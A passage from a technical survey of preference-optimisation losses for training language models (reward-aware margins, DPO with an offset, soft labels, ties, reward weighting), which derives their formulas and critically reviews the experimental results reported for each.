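The DPO and SimPO figures in the on-policy columns come from the SimPO paper, which appeared months before the Skywork reward model. Part of MPO and REFA's lead over them, which is largest for Llama, may therefore come from better reward scores rather than a better loss. Training in rounds, with new responses each time, brought further gains. After three rounds, Llama reached 53.8 per cent with MPO and 52.2 per cent with REFA, compared with 38.8 per cent for SPPO, an earlier method that also trains in rounds.

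Gupta and colleagues conclude that weighting works especially well off-policy, where the scores are reliable, and that the unweighted loss does well on-policy, where noise in the reward model is a greater concern. The reasoning is plausible. A response may score far from the mean because it is unusually good or bad, or because the reward model has badly misjudged it, and in the second case exponential weights would magnify the mistake.

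Their experiments do not test this, because they include no on-policy run of W-REFA. The on-policy runs of REFA-Dynamic may also have been weighted, since the list of settings gives them a weight of α = 1.0. The one direct comparison, in the MPO experiments, suggests the opposite. Weighting raised the on-policy win rate from 28.2 to 29.5 per cent for Mistral and from 49.0 to 52.1 per cent for Llama, but with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each figure, neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance.

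## Reward-aware preference optimisation: matching the size of the reward gap

MPO and REFA use rewards to decide how hard to push each response, but they don't set a target margin between two responses. Other methods use the reward gap to set that target. NVIDIA took this approach with Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. A reward model had ranked most of the preference pairs, so NVIDIA already knew most of the gaps. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) notes that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were much worse. DPO tries to widen the margin in both cases, which in NVIDIA's view leads to overfitting and needless "unlearning" of good rejected responses.

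NVIDIA had seen signs of this in its own DPO stage. The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell, even when the chosen ones were good, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA first tried to fix these problems by adding a supervised term for the chosen responses, and then introduced a new loss, reward-aware preference optimisation.

### A target for the margin

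The new loss starts from the KL-regularised optimum, where the margin between two responses equals their reward gap. Training can therefore penalise the distance between the two:

L = D[m ‖ η(r(w) − r(l))]

Here m is the margin, η is a number that rescales the rewards, and D is some measure of distance. NVIDIA turned both quantities into win probabilities and took the KL divergence between them. With b for the scaled gap, this is

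D[m ‖ b] = σ(b) log(σ(b)/σ(m)) + (1 − σ(b)) log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(m)))

The slope with respect to m is σ(m) − σ(b), so the push towards a larger margin is σ(b) − σ(m), which is zero when m = b.

NVIDIA used η = 1, so the target margin is 0.2 for responses scored 9.0 and 8.8, and 6 for responses scored 9.0 and 3.0. The initial push is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second, whereas DPO starts both at 0.50. If both margins reach 1, the second pair still gets a push of +0.27, but the first gets −0.18, which restores some of the 8.8 response's relative probability.

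For a single pair, this loss has the same gradient as InfoNCA with α = 1/η. NVIDIA's setting keeps the target soft when the two rewards are nearly equal, whereas Chen and colleagues' default corresponds to η = 100, which makes the target sharper.

NVIDIA started from the DPO-trained model and ran three rounds on 300,000 examples, using each round's result as the reference policy for the next.

| Test | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
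|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge, %) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming, %) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions, %) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

Every score ended higher than it began. But the DPO stage had used only 160,000 examples, with stricter filtering of the chosen responses, and the table doesn't show results for further DPO training on the new data. Some of the improvement, including the 18-point rise on IFEval, may therefore come from the data. Resetting the reference policy also loosens the limit on the margin. A pair that appears in all three rounds with a gap of 0.2 could shift by 0.6 in total.

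### Two distances

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises the loss into a framework in which the distance, the source of the reward and the number of responses can vary. It covers the squared distance, ½(m − b)², as well as the KL distance.

Several familiar losses are special cases. With the KL distance, an infinite gap makes σ(b) equal to 1 and leaves −log σ(m), which is DPO. A finite gap that is the same for every pair gives DPO with smoothed labels. With the squared distance, a gap fixed at ½ gives IPO, and the reward model's gap gives distilled DPO. Direct Nash optimisation sets a response's reward to its average chance of beating a response from the current model, so no gap can exceed 1. SimPO is a special case only if its extra margin is removed and the "reference policy" is not a valid probability distribution.

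Both distances have the same target but differ in which errors they penalise most. When a margin is one point below its target, the squared distance gives a gradient of size 1 for any pair. The KL distance gives 0.24 for the near tie, whose target is 0.2, but only 0.004 for the clear win, whose target is 6. A margin of 5 already implies a win probability of 99.3 per cent, and adding the remaining point barely changes it. Errors in large rewards therefore affect training less under the KL distance, and the later part of training concentrates on close pairs.

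For more than two responses, the KL distance compares two softmaxes, as InfoNCA does. The squared distance first reduces each reward by the average of the other rewards in the group. In the running example, this gives 3.07 for the response scored 9.0 and 2.80 for the one scored 8.8, so both rise at first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues show that when the responses come from the current model, the squared-distance version is the same as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

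### A test with a perfectly known reward

To compare the losses, Sun, Zhang and colleagues treated the scores from NVIDIA's reward model as ground truth. The same model scored the training data and graded the final models, so errors in the rewards could not affect the comparison. They started from Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and built the data from 120,000 real user prompts. Each offline pair contained the best response and another chosen at random. The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting points on new prompts from the same source.

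| Loss | Responses per prompt | 8B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2, offline | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 2, offline | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KL distance | 2, offline | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| KL distance | 4, offline | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Squared distance | 2, offline | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Squared distance | 4, offline | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| KL distance | 4, online | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared distance (RLOO) | 4, online | 77.9 | 78.5 |

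Offline, DPO did as well as the KL distance even though it ignored the size of the reward gaps. This does not fit well with NVIDIA's diagnosis, because perfectly accurate rewards should have favoured the method that used them. The scale of the rewards may explain part of the result. The best 8B model averaged only 0.38 points more than its starting point but won 79 per cent of comparisons, so a few tenths of a point was a large difference. The researchers searched η between 1 and 100 for the offline KL runs, and values in the upper part of that range turn such gaps into nearly hard labels. When the scaled gaps and margins are small, the KL distance is also close to (m − b)²/8, a scaled-down squared distance. The KL distance clearly outperformed the squared distance, which therefore suggests that the best η was well above 1.

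Using four responses rather than two made little difference, whereas Gupta and colleagues had found steady gains from larger groups with MPO. Online training raised the win rate by 2 to 18 points for both distances and both model sizes. It was more stable with the KL distance, since several 70B runs with the squared distance crashed and none with the KL distance did.

### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, change DPO less. They subtract a number Δ from the margin before applying the logistic function:

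L = −log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α f(score(w) − score(l))

The function f increases with the gap, and α sets the strength of the offset rather than acting as a temperature. In a Bradley-Terry model with random errors in the judge's perception, σ(m − Δ) is the probability that the better response appears better by more than the offset Δ. A larger gap increases Δ, so the margin m must also be larger to give the same loss.

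The offset is not a target at which training stops. As in DPO, the push, here σ(Δ − m), never reaches zero.

Amini and colleagues mostly use the logarithm of the gap with α = 1. The loss then simplifies. If g is the gap,

−log σ(m − log g) = log(1 + g exp(−m))

and the first push is g/(1 + g). A gap of 1 gives an offset of zero and ordinary DPO. A gap of 6 gives an offset of 1.79, but a gap of 0.2 gives −1.61.

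| Gap | DPO | KL distance, η = 1 | Offset equal to the gap | Offset equal to log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

(The figures are the first pushes on the margin.)

An offset equal to the reward gap pushes a near tie slightly harder than DPO does. An offset equal to the logarithm of the gap reduces the push to a third of DPO's, much like the methods that weight each pair's gradient. If training stops once the push on a pair has fallen to 0.05, DPO leaves both the near tie and the clear win with a margin of 2.9, while the logarithmic offset leaves the near tie at 1.3 and the clear win at 4.7.

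The logarithmic offset is zero at a reward gap of 1, so its sign depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying all scores by ten adds 2.3 to every offset, which makes the offset for the near tie positive. In the first experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier gave rewards between 0 and 2, so no offset could exceed 0.69. Two positive reviews with rewards of 1.95 and 1.90 would have an offset of −3.0. The method probably worked there more by reducing the push on close pairs than by requiring large margins for clear wins.

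The offset worked. Amini and colleagues trained models with each method at many values of β and picked out the ones that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the reference policy. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all of these models had used an offset, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds had. In a similar experiment on toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. Using the logarithm of the reward gap was also more efficient than using the plain gap, since it reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the plain gap reached the same reward at about 1.

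The results for summaries were weaker. Amini and colleagues used human quality scores on a seven-point scale and had GPT-4 compare the two methods on 100 prompts. The offset model won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result is clearly above 50.

### Does a gap of 0.2 always mean the same thing?

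The main objection to matching reward gaps is that it needs calibrated rewards, in which a given gap represents the same strength of preference for every prompt. An error that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally cancels in the gap, and a developer can correct a uniform stretch of the scale by adjusting η or β. But if a reward model spreads its scores three times as widely on poems as on arithmetic problems, equally strong preferences get target margins that differ by a factor of three. Random noise can also be larger than a small gap. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than three times the 0.2 gap between scores of 9.0 and 8.8.

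NVIDIA addressed this by building a better reward model, trained to predict human ratings of five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, instead of the winners of comparisons. Its developers found that this captures finer differences between similar responses. On the part of the RewardBench test where the two responses are hard to tell apart, the model picked the better one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for NVIDIA's previous language model judge. This is good evidence that the model orders close pairs well, but the test does not measure whether the model's reward gaps are the right size.

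Sun, Zhang and colleagues avoided the issue in their main test by using the reward model as the true judge. When they instead trained a new reward model on the preference data and used it online, the win rate with the KL distance fell from 78.6 to 57.3 per cent for the 8B model and from 85.7 to 52.9 per cent for the 70B model. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Sun, Zhang and colleagues recommend online training only with a strong reward model or a reliable automatic check. Amini and colleagues accept that the right scaling may depend on the task and suggest collecting data on how strongly people prefer a response. Later methods mostly try to avoid relying on calibrated scores.

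### Margins from the model's own confidence

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two pairs of responses about stress at work. In the first pair, outdoor sport at weekends scores 0.9 and stretching during breaks scores 0.8, so the preference between them is doubtful. In the second, talking to friends and family scores 0.8 and getting drunk scores 0.1, so there is little doubt about the preference. The paper's method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target margin γ_i, which acts as an offset, but it measures the gap by the model's current margin instead of an outside score.

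The method chooses a target γ_i for each pair by minimising −log σ(m_i − γ_i) plus a penalty for making the targets too unequal. The slope of the first term with respect to γ_i is σ(γ_i − m_i), which is steepest where the model's margin m_i for the labelled winner is smallest, so those pairs get the smallest targets. In practice, the targets rose with the margin along an S-shaped curve and stayed within a narrow range. Sun, Wu and colleagues show that this resembles giving softer labels to doubtful pairs.

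This approach does not require calibrated rewards, but the model's margin measures what it has learned so far, which may differ from the strength of the preference. When DPO training begins, every margin is zero, so a near tie and a clear win have the same target. Later, a clear win that the model has failed to learn can look the same as a pair with a doubtful label.

Adding γ-PO to SimPO, which already has a fixed target margin, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.1 points for Llama-3-8B, 1.9 for Mistral-7B, 1.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 5.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The standard errors were about 1.4 points. With Mistral, the average gain over two benchmarks was 2.1 points on the original data, 1.4 after the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels, and 1.6 after they flipped 20 per cent. The gain should have grown with more flipped labels if it came from resisting bad labels.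 But random flips also affect pairs with a clear winner, so this does not directly test near ties. The method adds almost no computing time, but it adds a setting for the strength of the penalty.

### Comparing one preference with another

People who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, therefore ask a judge only which of two preferences is stronger. For example, the preference for 9.0 over 3.0 is stronger than the one for 9.0 over 8.8. The weaker pair's margin then becomes the offset for the stronger pair:

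L = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

Training treats m_weak as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Early versions were unstable because the margins had no limit. Chittepu and colleagues now clip m_weak between zero and a maximum and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

This needs only the order of the gaps, not their sizes. It also changes how often the model trains on near ties, because a pair contributes a gradient only when its gap is the wider of the two. If pairs are compared at random, a pair with a wider gap than 10 per cent of the others trains the model in 10 per cent of its comparisons, and one with a wider gap than 90 per cent does so in 90 per cent. Another scheme matches every pair with two weaker ones, so that all pairs train the model equally often.

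Chittepu and colleagues provide some direct evidence on near ties. They compared the two schemes by training Llama-3.2-3B on comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's scores. With equal attention, the model's implicit rewards picked the better response 80 per cent of the time, up from 71 per cent, mainly because of better results on close pairs. But the model's answers beat DPO's in only 57.8 per cent of cases, compared with 62.4 per cent for random comparisons. The accuracy of the implicit rewards even rose slightly when the researchers replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain probably came from the sampling scheme and not the information in the labels.

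DPO with an offset equal to the score gap reached 61.3 per cent in the same test, which is within the margin of error of the result for random comparisons. With these scores, the order of the gaps was therefore about as useful as their sizes. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger and agreed with the scores' ordering 75 per cent of the time. The new method then beat DPO in 62.2 per cent of cases, compared with 56.9 per cent for the score-based offset.

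### A relative gap

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, also avoid outside scores, but they measure separation as a ratio. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, as in SimPO. The relative gap is

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

One pair might have average log-probabilities of −1 and −3, and another −10 and −30. The plain differences are 2 and 20, but the relative gap is 0.5 for both, so the two pairs count as equally separated.

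The relative gap has the advantage of being unitless. Multiplying both values by β doesn't change it, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Training raises the relative gap towards a single target, ξ, and nearly stops for a pair once it has passed that target. To reach ξ = 0.35, the rejected response's average log-probability must be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's.

The ratio discards the absolute size of the difference. A pair at −0.1 and −0.3 has a relative gap of 0.5, while a pair at −3.0 and −3.2, with the same difference of 0.2, has a relative gap of 0.03. The loss therefore treats the first pair as well separated but keeps widening the gap in the second. The ratio also contains no explicit reward, so a pair scored 9.0 and 8.8 has the same target as a pair scored 9.0 and 3.0. If the model's probabilities for the two pairs match, the loss pushes the responses apart equally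 strongly in both.

Fan and colleagues set ξ from the distribution of relative gaps before training. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model ranked the data, because they then expect many close pairs, and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. With this rule, length-adjusted win rates were 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's for all four models tested. When they used the 99.9th percentile on Llama-3 data with close pairs, the win rate dropped from 57.5 to 19.2 per cent, below the untrained model's 24.0, and the output became repetitive.

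A developer could not have predicted this from the measured gaps. The two Llama-3 datasets, one "low-gap" and one "high-gap", have almost the same gap distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.35 and 0.33. The choice depends on knowing how good the reward model was, so the reliability of its scores matters even though the loss never uses them.

Another of their experiments shows that a large fixed margin can work very badly for close pairs. With SimPO on Pythia-2.8B, lowering the target margin from 6 to 1 raised the win rate on low-gap data from 3 to 49 per cent and hardly changed it on high-gap data. The comparison overstates the contrast, because β was 2 for the low-gap data and 10 for the high-gap data. A target of 6 therefore required a difference in average log-probability of 3 for the low-gap pairs but only 0.6 for the high-gap pairs.

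### Dividing by uncertainty

How reliable a preference is may also depend on the prompt, for instance when the task is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine human ratings of preference strength with a learned number q for each prompt, which is larger where preferences seem less certain. With Δ for the margin that the strength rating calls for, they try two formulas in place of m − Δ in the loss:

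m/q − Δ and (m − Δ)/q

In the first formula, a larger q raises the margin needed to pass the threshold from Δ to qΔ. In the second, the threshold stays at Δ, and q controls how sharply the loss changes near it. For a slight preference with Δ = 1, the first push under the second formula is 0.73 at q = 1, 0.31 at q = 2 and 1.76 at q = ½.

Most prompts have only one comparison, which is too few to estimate how uncertain that prompt is. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how far their margins differ from Δ on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict q, kept between ½ and 2, from the prompt. It tends to predict larger values for prompts where the auxiliary models fall short of the required margin. The researchers acknowledge that these shortfalls may come from a hard task or a poor auxiliary model as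 well as from disagreement among annotators. Differences in response length can also distort q, so a third version divides each log-probability ratio by the number of tokens.

They tested these versions against several of the other methods on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people rated how strongly they preferred one response over another. The table shows win rates against DPO on 800 prompts, with a separate reward model as the judge.

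| Method | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offset from strength rating, q = 1 | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| DPO with an offset | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| γ-PO with DPO | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| m/q − Δ | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| (m − Δ)/q | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| (m − Δ)/q, per token | 61.5 | 65.3 |
| The same with q = 1 | – | 56.6 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points. DPO with an offset was not clearly better than plain DPO for either model, and γ-PO was better only for the smaller one. For the 8B model, the learned q added almost 9 points to the per-token version but only one point to the version without length correction. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not fully retune the rival methods. The five auxiliary models also add to the compute needed for training.

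## Soft labels and ties: smaller updates for equally good responses

Matching a margin to a reward gap works only if developers can trust the size of the gap. A less demanding approach keeps the comparison but weakens its label when the outcome is doubtful. Such outcomes are common. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels, from human and model annotators alike. It adds that 10 per cent more noise can lower DPO's win rate by 30 per cent.

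### Label smoothing

In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO). It replaces the hard label with a probability p that the first response is better:

L = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The soft-label loss equals DPO's average loss over repeated labels with a win rate of p, but it needs only one example, labelled with p itself. The push on the margin m is therefore again p − σ(m), and the best margin is log(p/(1 − p)). If p comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the best margin equals the reward gap, as in NVIDIA's gap-matching loss. It is 0.2 for responses with rewards of 9.0 and 8.8, and 6 for responses with rewards of 9.0 and 3.0.

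A developer who knows only the overall error rate might set p = 0.9 for every pair. The best margin is then 2.2 for both pairs. That limits the damage from a wrong label but does not distinguish a near tie from a clear win.

*ROPO* instead limits the damage by adding a bounded term to the DPO loss. With the usual weights, its loss is 2σ(−m) − 0.1 log σ(m), whose gradient with respect to the margin m has size 0.55 at a margin of zero but only 0.11 at −5. The size of DPO's gradient rises from 0.50 to 0.99 over the same range. The bounded term therefore reduces the influence of labels that contradict what the model has already learned, whether or not the two responses are nearly tied.

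cDPO updates the model whenever a pair's margin differs from its target, even if the two responses are exactly tied. At p = 0.5 the target margin is zero, so a tied pair gets no push at the start of training, when every margin is zero. But pairs share parameters, so training on other pairs may later have raised the tied pair's margin to 2. The push is then 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, about three times as large as DPO's push in the opposite direction.

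This correction can help when clear wins have taught the model to favour long answers, because a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length alone does not matter. It can also do harm. If the clear wins taught the model to check its arithmetic, and one answer in a tied pair does so but is badly written, returning that pair's margin to zero weakens a useful habit. A zero margin restores the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the reference policy, so it does not necessarily make them equally probable.

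### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, regard these corrections as unnecessary and want a tie to produce no update at all. Their method, GDPO, replaces the probabilities of the winner and loser with weighted geometric averages of both responses' probabilities:

π(w) → π(1)^p π(2)^(1−p)

π(l) → π(1)^(1−p) π(2)^p

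It does the same for the reference policy. These averages would need normalisers to be proper probabilities, but the normalisers are hard to estimate, so the method treats them as constants and drops them. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

[p − (1 − p)] log π(1) + [(1 − p) − p] log π(2) = (2p − 1) log(π(1)/π(2))

The margin in the DPO loss is therefore multiplied by 2p − 1:

L = −log σ((2p − 1)m)

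and the push is (2p − 1) σ(−(2p − 1)m). The factor 2p − 1 is 0.10 for 9.0 against 8.8 and 0.995 for 9.0 against 3.0. At an exact tie it is zero, whatever the margin.

At the start of training, the push is (2p − 1)/2 = p − ½, so GDPO and cDPO make identical updates. The updates diverge as the margins grow.

| Margin | DPO, either pair | cDPO, near tie | GDPO, near tie | cDPO, clear win | GDPO, clear win |
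|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | +0.43 | +0.05 | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.33 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.44 | +0.04 | +0.004 | +0.007 |

All three losses behave almost alike for the clear win. cDPO strongly corrects the margin in either direction for the near tie, while GDPO pushes weakly towards the better response and never away from it.

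Multiplying by 2p − 1 also removes much of the training signal when most labels are moderate. Furuta and colleagues compensate with a larger β. On their planning data, DPO worked best at β = 0.1 and GDPO at β = 0.3. Only the product β(2p − 1) matters in GDPO, so at β = 0.3 a pair with p = 2/3 gets exactly the loss that DPO would give it at β = 0.1. The clear win has an effective β of 0.30, which triples its signal relative to DPO, while the near tie has an effective β of 0.03, which leaves it with less than a third of the signal DPO would give it.

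### Experiments with soft labels

Furuta and colleagues got soft labels by asking a large model, PaLM 2-L, which of two responses was better and applying a softmax to its scores for the two possible answers. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce position bias. In popular preference datasets these labels mostly fell close to 0.5 or above 0.95, so the researchers generated new pairs with more moderate labels. They also built a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film.

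They then trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred its answers to PaLM 2-L's own.

| Data | Before preference training (%) | DPO (%) | cDPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plans | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plans, without labels of 0.8 or more | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
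| Plans, mostly low-confidence labels | 47.7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

GDPO beat DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 points in every row. The advantage did not grow when the researchers removed the confident labels from the planning data, although the factor 2p − 1 should matter most without them. cDPO's deficit against DPO did grow, from 7 points to 16. On the original pairs, with their more extreme labels, cDPO stayed within about a point of DPO and GDPO led by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters gave the same ranking on the plans.

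Each setting had only one training run, and the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. That model agreed with human judges on 81 per cent of the plans. cDPO also used DPO's β of 0.1 on most of the data. Its moderate targets might have needed a smaller β to move the trained model as far, so part of its deficit may come from tuning.

For IPO, the conservative version changes the target margin from ½ to p − ½, which is 0.05 for the near tie. The geometric version keeps the target at ½ and multiplies the squared loss by (2p − 1)², which is 0.01 for the near tie. (Replacing the margin m with (2p − 1)m in the IPO loss would have raised the near tie's target to 5, which the paper's formula avoids.) The geometric version scored 1.7 to 5.4 points higher than the conservative one on all six datasets.

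Changing the target worked worse, even though cDPO was on average the most accurate of the three DPO versions at picking the preferred plan. DPO's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on familiar pairs to between 62 and 66 per cent on pairs that included plans from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Furuta and colleagues explain the mismatch with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions and a reward that rises steadily across them. The training data had two peaks, one among low-reward actions. cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy still had its highest peak at a low reward, while DPO and GDPO moved that peak to a high reward.

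The reference weights can outweigh an accurately learned reward, as in the KL-regularised optimum. The experiments always chose the most probable next token when generating text, so the position of the peak mattered more than the shape of the distribution. A smaller β would also have moved the peak in the toy problem, without exaggerating the preferences.

### Giving a tie its own probability

A soft label of 0.5 might mean that judges disagree or that each of them sees no difference. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish these cases, because one response must always win. Two extensions of the model, from 1967 and 1970, add a tie as a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds each of them into DPO.

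P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive small differences. A judge sees the true difference d plus a random error with a logistic distribution, and declares a winner only if the result exceeds a threshold θ in either direction. This gives

P(first wins) = σ(d − θ)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − θ)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − θ) − σ(−d − θ)

Roger Davidson objected that this breaks Luce's choice rule, under which the ratio of the two win probabilities must equal the ratio of the worths. Davidson's model preserves it by treating the tie as a third option whose worth is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

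P(first wins) = w_1 / (w_1 + w_2 + 2ν√(w_1 w_2))

P(tie) = 2ν√(w_1 w_2) / (w_1 + w_2 + 2ν√(w_1 w_2))

Chen, Yang and colleagues set θ = log 3 and ν = 1 so that equally good responses tie half the time in both models. The probabilities for the running example at temperature 1 are as follows.

| Model | 9.0 against 8.8: win, tie, loss | 9.0 against 3.0: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.550, –, 0.450 | 0.998, –, 0.002 |
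| Rao-Kupper | 0.289, 0.496, 0.214 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.001 |
| Davidson | 0.276, 0.499, 0.226 | 0.907, 0.090, 0.002 |

Replacing d with the margin m and taking the negative logarithm of the observed outcome's probability gives a loss. For a win, the Rao-Kupper loss is −log σ(m − θ). Amini and colleagues use the same loss, except that their offset varies between pairs. For a tie, the push is σ(θ − m) − σ(θ + m). It is zero at m = 0 and −0.67 at m = 2, so it moves the margin back towards zero more strongly than cDPO does.

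With ν = 1 and worths of exp(r), the Davidson loss is a form of label smoothing. The probability of a win simplifies to σ(m/2)² and that of a tie to 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). These are the probabilities of winning both, and of winning exactly one, of two independent comparisons that each have half the margin. The loss for a win is then −2 log σ(m/2), and the loss for a tie is −log σ(m/2) − log σ(−m/2) plus a constant. Apart from the constant and a factor of two, these are the cDPO losses with half the β, p = 1 for wins and p = 0.5 for ties.

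### Adding tied pairs to the data

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The summarisation data had no scores, so the researchers first trained a DPO model on all of it and then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. These tied pairs made up 15 per cent of the data.

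Ordinary DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner. The table shows the best translation score, the summaries' best win rate against human-written ones, and a win rate from a run that stayed closer to the starting model. The KL divergence from the starting model is in brackets.

| Loss and data | Translation score | Best summary win rate (%) | Summary win rate at lower KL (%) |
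|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 37.5 | – |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5 (57) | 63.7 (10) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18) | 69.5 (71) | 57.4 (17) |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (12) | 68.0 (12) | 68.0 (12) |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13) | 71.5 (54) | 67.6 (13) |

(The translation column leaves out a DPO run that scored 67.7 by producing text three times too long.)

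Adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO lowered quality in both translation and summarisation. The two tie-aware losses matched DPO's best translation score with less than half its KL divergence from the starting model, and produced better summaries at a similar divergence. The win rates were calculated from 256 summaries, so each has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

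A smaller French-English experiment, with about 800 pairs of each kind, was less favourable. The best score for each loss was between 76.4 and 76.6. Several Rao-Kupper runs produced translations 20 to 57 per cent too long, even though they stayed fairly close to the starting model.

The winner labels on tied pairs seem to have carried almost no information. Swapping the winners and losers of all the tied summary pairs changed DPO's win rate from 58.6 to 60.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. On the translation data, DPO hardly increased the margins of the tied training pairs, and it increased the margins of the clear pairs much less than when it was trained without ties.

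Leaving ties out also has a drawback. On new translation pairs at β = 0.1, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave ties an average margin of 0.7, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, and which one varied from pair to pair. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. When the Rao-Kupper formulas were used to classify new pairs, the model trained on clear pairs correctly classified 33 per cent of the ties and 87 per cent of the clear wins. The model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss correctly classified 72 per cent of the ties and 75 per cent of the clear wins.

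These ties came from scores or model margins rather than human annotators. Chen, Yang and colleagues found no large preference dataset in which annotators had marked ties, and noted that annotation guidelines usually tell people to pick a winner. It is therefore unclear whether ties marked by people behave the same way, or whether equally good responses should tie half the time.

### Weighting pairs by reward gap

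A developer who has scores for the responses can also keep the hard label and multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the reward gap. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems, such as choosing which places to visit on a limited travel budget. Its example shows why an unweighted loss can go wrong.

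In the first of two pairs of solutions, the better one scores 10 points more, and the model's log-probabilities for the two differ by only 0.01. In the second, the better solution scores only 0.01 more, but its log-probability is 50 lower than the other's. With β = 0.05, the model gives the correct ordering a probability of 50 per cent in the first pair and 8 per cent in the second. The loss therefore weights the first pair's update by 0.50 and the second's by 0.92, even though the solutions in the second pair score almost the same.

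The weight is

ω = 1 + λ × gap / (average gap in the batch)

If these two pairs were the whole batch, λ = 1 would change the pushes to 1.50 and 0.93. At λ = 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues used for some problems, they would be nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.93. Since the weight never drops below 1, it strengthens the push for large gaps without weakening it for small ones. The six pairs in the running example have an average gap of 3.47, which gives the near tie a weight of 1.06 and the clear win a weight of 2.73.

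The version they tested adds a constant penalty for confidence:

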